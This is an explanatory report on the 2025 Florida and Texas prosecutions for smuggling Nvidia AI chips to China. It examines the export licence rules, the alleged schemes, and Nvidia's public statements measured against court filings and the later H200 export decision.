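# Nvidia's statements on the H100 and H200 smuggling prosecutions of late 2025

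## The export rules and the two smuggling cases

In November and December 2025 the US Justice Department announced two prosecutions over the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China, the first in Florida and the second in Texas. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to run large AI models, responded to both in nearly the same words, saying that even older chips sold on the secondary market face strict scrutiny. It did not define "secondary market", which ordinarily means resale by someone other than the maker or its authorised sellers. Nvidia's statement is open to dispute. The main buyer in the Texas case got his chips directly from Lenovo, a large company that builds Nvidia's products into servers. In both cases, according to court papers, hundreds of chips reached China or Hong Kong before agents stopped later shipments.

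### The licence rule

US law requires companies to get a licence before exporting certain sensitive goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides who gets one. On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the requirement to advanced AI chips bound for China, including Hong Kong. A revision released on 25 October 2023, in force from 17 November, added chips that Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market after the first restrictions.

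The rule goes by performance and not by product name. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit of a BIS agent against Fanyue Gong, one of the Texas defendants, gives two tests. A chip needs a licence if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, or if that score is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. The first quantity is, roughly, the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and it catches smaller or slower chips that a buyer could gang together. (O'Neill lists both tests under the 2022 rule, though the density test only arrived with the 2023 revision.)

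The relevant chips are, from oldest to newest, the A100, the H100 and the H200. All are graphics processing units, or GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the licensing threshold. The H100 and H200 score about three times as much. A chip that is old by Nvidia's standards can therefore still need a licence for China. All three needed one throughout the period of both cases, as did the baseboards in the Texas case, which are circuit boards that join up to eight GPUs and slot into a server.

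*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the parallel affidavit against the other Texas defendant, Benlin Yuan, notes that sales to customers in places such as Taiwan or Thailand would not have required a licence. A smuggler could therefore name a false customer in one of those places instead of forging a licence. The Commerce Department has since moved to narrow that gap. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), it announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would also need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

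The offence is exporting the H100 and H200 to China without a licence, but prosecutors have sometimes overstated the rule. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas wrote in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that their export to China "is strictly prohibited".

### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia mostly sells its GPUs to server makers, such as Lenovo, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), rather than to the people who run them. The GPUs often come mounted on baseboards. The server makers build them into complete systems or resell the boards. Their customers may be end users, such as companies with data centres, or resellers, whose buyers may resell in turn.

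Each sale puts the next buyer one step further from Nvidia, and each seller is responsible for finding out who the end user is. Diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the declared one, can start at any of these steps. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said in The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) that even if Nvidia's own checks were perfect, chips could still be diverted if a server maker's checks were poor. In the Florida case, prosecutors say diversion started among small resellers, while in the Texas case it started as soon as the products left the server maker.

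### The Florida case

Agents arrested four people on 19 November 2025: Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen in Tampa, Brian Raymond in Alabama and Cham Li in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a press release issued the next day, outlines the indictment. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy that ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and used a Tampa company, Janford Realtor LLC, as a front. Ho and Li owned and controlled the company, which never took part in a property deal despite its name.

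According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), Ho, Chen and Li looked for customers in China who wanted Nvidia GPUs, then placed orders through Janford and a second, unnamed American company. Ho and others bought the chips from several vendors, including Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama. The chips went to Malaysia and Thailand, then to China. In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US attorney Gregory Kehoe asked "what in heaven's name" a Tampa realty company was doing sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand.

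The indictment covers four shipments. The first two carried 400 A100s, the oldest of the three chip models involved, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the third, ten HPE supercomputers containing H100s, and the fourth, 50 H200s. Prosecutors say that none of the four defendants applied for a licence and that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The government wants to confiscate the 50 H200s. It did not explain in its announcement how agents learned of the two shipments they stopped.

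All four face charges of conspiring to break the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the licence rule. They also face export, smuggling and money-laundering conspiracy charges. Ho faces nine further counts of money laundering, and Raymond faces seven. Each export count carries up to 20 years in prison.

### The Texas case

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a larger investigation run from Houston. Its central figure is Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who had pleaded guilty two months earlier, along with his company, Hao Global LLC. The Wire China reported, based on the plea agreement and other court filings, that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million, and that two Chinese companies paid Hao Global for them through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

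In its first order, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the goods at Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

The second order, five times the size of the first, was for 300 baseboards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three deliveries, the first of 32 boards. When Hsu tried to send those boards out through Atlanta in February, BIS agents detained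 them. The agents had found "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

The prices hang together. With eight GPUs to a board, the two orders and the overall total come out at almost the same price per chip:

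| Purchase | GPUs | Price | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 baseboards, October 2024 | 480 | $10.8 million | $22,500 |
| 300 baseboards, January 2025 | 2,400 | $55.6 million | about $23,200 |
| Whole agreement with Lenovo | about 7,000 | about $160 million | about $22,900 |

This is some evidence that the $160 million is Lenovo's selling price and not a black-market valuation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* uses the figure for all the chips that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export". O'Neill's affidavit says that Hao Global bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from a "U.S. Global Technology Company", evidently Lenovo. The two orders in the table add up to $66.4 million, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that Hsu agreed to buy far more than Hao Global ever paid for, though "at least"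 leaves room for other purchases. The $160 million overstates the value of the chips that reached China, perhaps by a wide margin. The Wire China traces only one order all the way to Hong Kong, and that order was worth $10.8 million.

After Atlanta, Hsu began sending goods through warehouses around New York City. O'Neill traces one Hao Global consignment from Lenovo's distribution centre, where it was ready for collection on 14 March 2025, to a New York warehouse the next day. According to the affidavit, workers at such warehouses covered Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand, and export papers described the GPUs as adapters. Some consignments then left for Canada. Papers from the same week in March show one going to the Hong Kong logistics company, and O'Neill believes it held Nvidia GPUs.

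On or about 10 May 2025, agents received information that pallets of GPUs bound for China were in a New Jersey warehouse. An employee of the logistics company that leased the building told them that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. O'Neill does not name the source. As Grunewald understands it, somebody reported the shipment "out of the goodness of their heart". On 12 May an undercover agent watched two workers change the labels, and one of them said it was for "export purposes". Agents took the goods away the next day.

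The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. According to Fox, one of them offered $1 million for its return, on condition that a team could inspect it first. Undercover agents watched the inspection on 27 May, and the money arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS agents detained everything. They counted 91 H200 baseboards (728 GPUs, at eight to a board), 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Supermicro servers, 14 boxes of loose H200 units and 23 baseboards that they could not identify because the labels had been altered. Fox values the goods at about $30.3 million.

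Not all of this came from Hsu. In the warehouse agents found an invoice from an American supplier for 100 H200s, with an Australian company as the buyer, and two shipping documents showing a Massachusetts retailer of Nvidia GPUs as the seller. The same retailer sold a separate batch of 85 A100s to a Singapore company, and that batch passed through the Virginia offices of the IT firm that Yuan ran. An employee there who was cooperating with investigators told them about it on 28 May. Agents tracked the chips to New Jersey and detained them on 6 June, two days before a booked flight that would have started them on their way to Taiwan. They were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each. (At that price the 400 A100s in the Florida case would come to some $3.1 million, which fits reasonably well with the $3.89 million in transfers.)

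The network therefore drew on a server maker and at least one retailer at the same time. In the two seizures whose origins the affidavits describe, agents acted on information that people had brought to them.

### What Hsu admitted and what prosecutors allege

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. KEDT (2025) lists the two offences as smuggling goods from the United States and unlawful export information activities, meaning false declarations about the goods and their destination. Their pleas cover the purchases from Lenovo and the invented end users, but do not establish anyone else's guilt.

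Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against them are so far unproven. O'Neill alleges that Gong hired the men who changed the labels and directed them through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. The evidence in the affidavit consists largely of messages from that chat and the account of one worker, whom police had arrested on an immigration charge. The worker told agents that Gong paid him but never explained what the relabelling was for. Gong faces up to ten years in prison.

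Fox alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy later, on 21 May 2025, eight days after agents had emptied the New Jersey warehouse. The affidavit accuses him of organising the inspection, agreeing that the inspectors would not mention China, helping to work out a false story for BIS and overseeing the storage of the 85 A100s. Because of the timing, it does not accuse him of buying or relabelling the chips from the warehouse. After the seizure he wrote that the company had to work out its response quickly, "based on the facts", and he later warned a colleague that manipulating the documents would be obvious. A jury might conclude from these messages that he was afraid of getting caught, or that he was reluctant to go along. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

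Press accounts have blurred this division. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) attributed the full $160 million to the charges against Gong and Yuan, but that total comes from the case against Hsu. The complaints tie Gong and Yuan mainly to the $30 million in New Jersey and, in Yuan's case, also to the 85 A100s. The Justice Department says the two men "independently conspired" with the Chinese companies.

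### Where the cases stand

The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison. The Wire China's 1 March account mentions his guilty plea but no sentence, and later coverage does not make clear whether the court has sentenced him.

Gong and Yuan were due to go on trial in Houston on 15 June 2026. Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed the trial without setting a new date, during a dispute over White House records on President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. That same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported, he dropped his demand that prosecutors hand over the records, which removed one threat to the case.

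There is no clear report of a plea or verdict in the Florida case. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, still described the case as allegations in May, as did EconoTimes on 1 December. The EconoTimes article covers five chip-smuggling prosecutions, including those in Tampa and Houston, and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence. It does not say which cases the judgments or the ruling came from, so one of them may be from the Florida or Texas case.

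## What Nvidia said, checked against the court papers

Nvidia is not a defendant in either case, and neither O'Neill nor Fox accuses it of anything in the Texas affidavits. The company responded mostly through short press statements, usually from an unnamed spokesperson, which repeat four claims: the chips were sold on the secondary market, they were an older generation, such sales face strict scrutiny, and data centres built from smuggled chips do not pay. The claim about age holds up best, though it matters less than it sounds. The claim about scrutiny is the hardest to assess, because Nvidia did not say who scrutinises the sales.

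### The statements in order

Nvidia's earliest statement, on 24 July 2025, came before both cases. It responded to a July Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China illegally, among them the B200, a Blackwell chip. A spokesperson said that trying to build data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". According to CNBC's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025), the reason was that data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

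In November, after a court unsealed the Florida indictment, Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo gave The Verge a longer statement, which Peters quotes in *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China*. Rizzo called the export system "rigorous and comprehensive" and said that "even small sales of older generation products on the secondary market are subject to ..." He then repeated the July argument, with "nonstarter" in place of "losing proposition", and added that Nvidia does not provide "any support or repairs for restricted products". Bloomberg also received the lines about the export system and small sales, as Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn reported in *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*.

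The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December. This time, according to CNBC's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025), the spokesperson's line began "even sales of older generation products", without the word "small". In a new sentence, the spokesperson said that millions of controlled GPUs were in service "at businesses, homes, and schools", and that Nvidia would keep working with the government and its customers "to ensure that second-hand smuggling does not occur".

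Jasper Ward of Reuters quoted the spokesperson as calling such sales "subject to strict security and review", where CNBC had "scrutiny" instead of "security". Axios' *DOJ: 2 men detained over scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* took "security" from Reuters. The word is probably a slip, because "scrutiny" matches what Rizzo had told The Verge three weeks earlier.

Later that week the news site The Information reported a different allegation, that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was training models on smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had allegedly set up data centres to satisfy Nvidia and its partners, then taken them apart and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive", a representative added, as quoted in Gizmodo's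 *Nvidia: Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are ‘Far-fetched’*. The denial covers only this method of smuggling, and DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwell chips another way. The Wire China later noted a Reuters report in which a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.

Nvidia gave The Wire China a fuller reply in early 2026. A spokesperson said the company sells mainly to "well-known partners" who work with it to ensure that sales follow the export rules. The spokesperson added that if Nvidia finds that someone is shipping its products in violation of those rules, it will "work with our partners and take appropriate action". The Wire China does not quote the spokesperson on a secondary market.

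Nvidia gave another version of its statement in the summer of 2026, after investigators in a separate case searched an Nvidia employee's workplace. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quoted a spokesperson as saying that "even relatively small exporters and shipments" face thorough review "on both sides of the globe". The sentence again included the word "small" but no longer mentioned older products or the secondary market.

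### Did the chips come from the secondary market?

Hao Global bought most of the Texas chips directly from Lenovo, which regularly sells Nvidia systems, so they did not come from the secondary market in the ordinary sense of the term. Hsu was a straw purchaser, meaning that he hid from Lenovo that the goods were for someone else. He and Hao Global paid $53 million of the roughly $160 million agreed, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

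The phrase better fits a smaller part of the Texas case, the 85 A100s that passed through Yuan's offices. They came from a retailer, but they were worth little more than one per cent of what Hao Global paid Lenovo.

The Florida case is the better match, since Raymond's company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips to Janford. According to Peters, Janford paid the company nearly $2 million. But Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the indictment describes the company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If Nvidia granted the licence, Raymond was an authorised seller, and the secondary market began with Janford.

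Nvidia may have meant something broader, counting any resale as a secondary sale. According to court documents obtained by CyberScoop, Hsu received money to buy chips on the pretence of legally reselling them to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. On this reading, Hao Global's sale to the company in Shenzhen took place on the secondary market, and Nvidia used the phrase correctly in both cases.

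Nobody reviewed this sale, because Hsu hid the Chinese buyer from Lenovo. If "secondary market" covers the sale, Nvidia's claim of strict scrutiny is wrong in this case.

"Second-hand smuggling" is even less accurate, since "second-hand" usually means used. Neither O'Neill nor Fox calls any of the goods used, and some details suggest that most were new. Hsu's chips came from Lenovo's distribution centre, boxes in the New Jersey warehouse had anti-tampering tape, and the H200 had only reached customers in 2024. It is less certain that the A100s were new, because Nvidia launched that chip in 2020. Fox does not give the condition of the 85 in Virginia, and the U.S. Department of Justice did not give the condition of the 400 in the Florida case when it announced the charges.

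Perhaps the spokesperson meant only smuggling by later buyers. But the mention of homes and schools also fits these cases poorly. Few households have a baseboard with eight H100s, which cost Hao Global $180,000. The controlled GPUs in people's homes are presumably high-end gaming cards, some of which are powerful enough to need a licence for export to China.

### How old is "older generation"?

The phrase is accurate as a description of Nvidia's product line. Blackwell was the current generation in late 2025, and every chip model prosecutors named in the two cases came before it. The A100 was two generations behind, though Hurtado and colleagues described it as still able to train and run AI models.

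The licence rule is based on performance, so none of this affects whether a chip needs a licence. Of the 2,880 GPUs in Hsu's first two orders, 1,600 were H200s, the newest of the three models, so the Texas buyers were not clearing out old stock.

Prosecutors in Houston went much further, calling the H100 and H200 "among the most advanced GPUs ever developed" in their version of the press release. The U.S. Department of Justice's national release has nearly the same paragraph about the chips but omits that sentence. Covering Katy reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, compared the difference between these chips and the weaker ones approved for export to the difference between "shooting a bullet and throwing a bullet".

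The two descriptions are compatible. Nvidia was comparing the chips with its own newest products, and Ganjei was comparing them with what a Chinese company could legally buy. Ganjei's comparison is more useful for judging how much a smuggled shipment matters, because the buyer's alternative to a smuggled H200 was a legal chip, not a Blackwell. CNBC likewise reported in December that the H200 was not Nvidia's state of the art but would be the most advanced model available to China if sales went ahead. The phrase "ever developed" still overstates how advanced the chips were, since Nvidia had already replaced them.

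### Whose scrutiny?

The scrutiny Nvidia refers to could be by Nvidia itself, server makers, distributors or the government. The court papers describe scrutiny by two of these, Lenovo (a server maker) and the government.

Lenovo's check did not stop either of Hsu's first two orders, although the end user he named was false both times.

There were reasons to doubt this customer. According to Covering Katy, Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, then ran it from a vacant office suite with a fake address. KEDT reported that Ganjei told a news conference it was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Its first order after ten idle years was for $10.8 million. It is unclear how far Lenovo looked into the company beyond asking Hsu about the end user.

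Hao Global was also still collecting GPUs from Lenovo in mid-March 2025, the month after BIS agents detained its boards in Atlanta. O'Neill does not say whether Lenovo knew about the detention. If it did, the March collection is much harder to explain, but agents may have kept the detention quiet to protect their investigation, in which case Lenovo had no new reason to refuse the order.

Lenovo told The Wire China that it has a "rigorous, industry-leading export compliance program" and has cooperated fully with the authorities. Hsu's guilty plea supports Lenovo's claim that he deceived the company, but does not settle whether a more careful seller would have detected the deception.

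Grunewald thinks this is the question to press. If the server maker was careless, he told The Wire China, "then Nvidia really isn't to blame". This seems right for Hsu's orders, since he dealt with Lenovo and the filings describe no contact between him and Nvidia. But the argument does less to support Nvidia's public statements. The company told The Wire China that it relies on partners to ensure that sales comply with the rules. If "strict scrutiny" includes the partners' checks, a false answer from a dormant company was enough to get past it.

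Federal agents did better, though not immediately. BIS caught the Atlanta shipment through its paperwork, but the two later seizures depended on tips. Neither affidavit mentions any alarm raised by routine export filings in the meantime. On 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company began declaring "adapters" bound for Canada. Fox writes that agents searched the company's export records in May.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, noted that the smugglers in the Texas case were operating inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore, and asked "how many more like them are there?" Prosecutions can't be used to work that out, because they only include the schemes that somebody noticed. Heim does not think the government should aim for zero smuggling, which would cost too much, but he wants sellers to do more due diligence.

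Neither Texas affidavit describes Nvidia checking a buyer or alerting an agent. This is weak evidence that the company did nothing, because O'Neill and Fox both say they included only enough to show probable cause, not everything they know. An agent seeking an arrest warrant has little reason to describe a chip designer's compliance work, and O'Neill does not identify the source of the New Jersey tip.

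A separate case gives Nvidia better support. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. Like Hsu, they allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* dates the purchase order to 29 December 2023. The Daily Signal reports that the purchases appeared to have collapsed by February 2024 and that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off federal law enforcement. The order was close in value to Hsu's whole agreement with Lenovo, and the companies' checks seem to have worked. But this too was an attempt to buy from a server maker, so it is evidence of scrutiny at the first sale and not on the secondary market.

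Nvidia has also reportedly tightened its checks on customers in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, citing the Financial Times, describes a new list less than half as long as the old one, limited to companies that passed tougher inspections. A cut that large suggests the earlier checks let through customers Nvidia no longer trusted, though some companies may have dropped off for unrelated reasons. The new list would not have stopped Hsu, who bought in the United States through a Texas company. According to a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, it was unclear whether the indictments and press reports had led Nvidia to revise its customer checks.

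### Do smuggled data centres pay?

Nvidia argues that building a data centre from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because data centres need support and Nvidia will not support smuggled products. The people paying for the Texas chips evidently disagreed. Lenovo charged Hao Global about $23,000 per GPU, and the Chinese buyers had to cover that plus the couriers, the warehouses and the middlemen's cut. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The purchases continued after Atlanta, and when the New Jersey goods disappeared, the intended recipients offered $1 million to get them back.

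The payments show that the buyers expected the chips to be worth the trouble, but not that the chips ran well in China. Some buyers may have planned to resell them and leave the maintenance to somebody else. Still, this trade probably wouldn't continue for long if the final users found the products useless.

If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, the owner of 2,400 GPUs, the number in Hsu's second order, would lose 240 a year, worth about $5.6 million at Lenovo's price. That is a serious loss on a $55.6 million purchase, but a buyer with no legal source of equally good chips might well accept it. The failure rate is an assumption, and a much higher one would strengthen Nvidia's argument.

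Other companies also have people who can maintain Nvidia's hardware. The Wire China identified the company behind the Hong Kong buyer in the second order as Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics firm that specialises in data centres. Yuan's firm, Asiacom Americas, installs and manages data centres, and its parent company's clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The complaints charge neither Shengda nor Asiacom and do not identify who would have operated the chips, but firms like these could presumably do some of the work Nvidia refuses to do.

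The argument is strongest for the largest data centres. Heim told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million GPUs that developers need for the most advanced AI models. Hsu's whole agreement with Lenovo was for around 7,000 chips, seven per cent of the smaller figure. But Heim added that such quantities could still go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Rizzo's point about "massive and complex systems" is much weaker for a few hundred GPUs in a university machine room.

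Nvidia disputes Heim's claim about the military. It pointed The Wire China to guidelines from China's military leadership and to government tenders that favour domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910. The spokesperson said China has enough of its own chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". The documents are evidence that the Chinese government wants its forces to buy domestic chips, but they do not rule out some use of American ones. Nvidia also did not address research institutions, the other users Heim had in mind.

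## The prosecutors' argument and the decision to allow H200 sales to China

Prosecutors in Houston took the military risk more seriously than Nvidia did. When they announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025, Ganjei called the H100 and H200 "the building blocks of AI superiority". Within hours, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Defence lawyers later used his announcement to argue against the prosecution, and for part of June 2026 it looked as if this argument might end the case.

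### What prosecutors said was at stake

In remarks published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Ganjei argued that the country that controls these chips will control AI, and that the country that controls AI "will control the future". Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* reports that at a press conference he gave designing weapons, operating drones and analysing intelligence data as examples of military use. Christopher Raia, who then headed the FBI's New York office, said the alleged conspiracy had helped China's "civil military fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces.

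All of this is about what the chips can do. When they announced the case, prosecutors did not trace any of the GPUs to a military user, and the Chinese parties they described were a logistics company and an AI company. They did not have to, because exporting the chips without a licence is an offence regardless of who receives them. But Ganjei's claim about the future is hard to apply to the roughly 7,000 GPUs in Hsu's agreement, which are far too few to decide who leads in AI. It is a better argument for the export rules as a whole, because without enforcement many more GPUs could reach China.

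Ganjei also said the GPUs were "nothing like the graphics cards you find in a home gaming computer", which makes the Nvidia spokesperson's remark about homes and schools seem irrelevant.

Ganjei called Hsu's plea "the first ever conviction for an AI diversion case". The Florida case doesn't contradict that, because Hsu pleaded guilty before agents had arrested anyone there. Ganjei also spoke of the "first arrest", which is true only if he meant the first in Operation Gatekeeper, since the Florida arrests came nine days before Yuan's.

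According to Click2Houston, investigators said that about $50 million in restricted technology had reached China and that they had kept about $100 million more from leaving. The total is close to the value of Hsu's agreement with Lenovo. Hao Global paid for only $53 million of that, so much of the $100 million is probably chips that Lenovo never delivered.

A week after the announcement, the law firm Arnold & Porter told companies in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) that prosecutors were still treating wilful export violations as national security crimes rather than compliance lapses. By then, the president's decision to allow H200 sales to China had made that position harder to explain.

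### The terms of the H200 decision

Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that 25% would go to the United States. According to *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025), the Commerce Department would vet the customers. The government would collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan, where they are made, and the chips would then go through a security review in the United States before leaving for China. Trump excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. He said that AMD, Intel and other American companies would get the same treatment.

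Nvidia said the decision to allow H200 sales "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". The company can welcome licensed sales while condemning smuggling, because a licensed sale brings it revenue and a customer it can support. Its praise is harder to reconcile with its habit of responding to smuggling cases by pointing out how old the chips are. The H200 was old enough to be described this way, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still considered it valuable enough to spend months lobbying for permission to sell it.

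The administration's reasoning was partly about Huawei, a Chinese company that makes rival chips. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, reported that some in the White House thought the restrictions had more or less failed, because Chinese companies had built excellent AI models anyway and Huawei was improving quickly. The government had tried offering the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, but China told its companies to stop buying it, which spared Huawei the competition. The White House hoped the H200 was good enough that China would allow it.

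Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had recently argued the opposite in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He said that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, objected to the size of the step because he estimated that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20.

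Both sides thought the H200 was important, but they disagreed about whether selling it would hold back Chinese chipmakers more than it would help Chinese AI developers. Ganjei's argument considers only the help to Chinese AI developers, which is why it fits so badly with the president's decision. The White House did not concede any conflict. On 11 December its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration "continues to maintain a strict export control regime", as Yang (2025) reported in *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*.

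### How many H200s has China bought?

Nvidia sold no H200s to China for months after the US announced that it would allow the sales. In Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), the White House AI adviser David Sacks said within days of the announcement that China was rejecting the chips. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 licence applications one by one, subject to security conditions. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

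Nvidia shipped the first licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 26 July. They made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" the licensed products to China. She did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. One likely reason is that Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

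Nvidia reported the sales in dollars, not chips. At the roughly $23,000 per GPU that Lenovo charged Hao Global, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 GPUs. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's own prices may be lower and the total covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200. Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. If all ten buyers had received that many, the total would also be about 100,000.

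Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval to enter mainland China. These can't all be in Nvidia's sales figures, because at Lenovo's price they would be worth nearly $14 billion, about four times the total sales Nvidia has reported under the new licences. Either most of them do not yet count as sales to China, or the reported number is too high.

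Even on the lower figures, the legal trade was soon much larger than the smuggling case. Hsu agreed to buy 3,160 H200s, less than a third of what one approved company received.

The halt may not last. In August Nvidia assumed it would earn no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter, then made $2.4 billion in such sales. Its November forecast again excluded China, but this time Kress also said that shipments had ended.

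### Does the new policy help the defendants?

Lawyers for one of the two Texas defendants awaiting trial argued that more information about Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might prove their client innocent, according to Bloomberg Tax. Prosecutors replied that nobody had a licence to send the chips to China at the time of the alleged scheme.

The dates support the prosecutors' argument, because both complaints were signed before Trump's announcement and the shipments they describe took place months earlier. Fox signed the complaint against Yuan on 28 November 2025, and O'Neill signed the one against Gong on 2 December. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department must enforce "the laws as they existed", even if the White House later loosens them. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation* (1936), the Supreme Court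 similarly allowed a prosecution over arms sales to Bolivia to go ahead even though President Roosevelt had since lifted the embargo.

Even if the new policy applied to past sales, the defence would have a problem, because exporters still need a licence. Trump made licences available for sales to approved customers, whose chips would first go through an American inspection. A seller who hid the buyer, relabelled the goods and never applied for a licence would still be breaking the law today. Rostoum made the related point that a black market undermines any attempt to control who gets the chips, even one that allows some sales.

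Trump's post also named only the H200. Of the GPUs Hsu agreed to buy, 3,872, more than half, were H100s, and the goods in New Jersey included A100 baseboards. The defence could argue that a government willing to sell the H200 can hardly regard weaker chips as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of Ganjei's press conference, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips are dangerous.

Intent is a more promising subject for the defence. Yuan's charge, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, requires a wilful violation, so his lawyers could try to show that he did not know the exports were illegal. Private White House discussions would help only if they were relevant to what he believed in the spring of 2025, and it is hard to see how they could be.

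The change could still influence a jury. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Liz Cannon, who once supervised export cases in the division that brought this one, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time.

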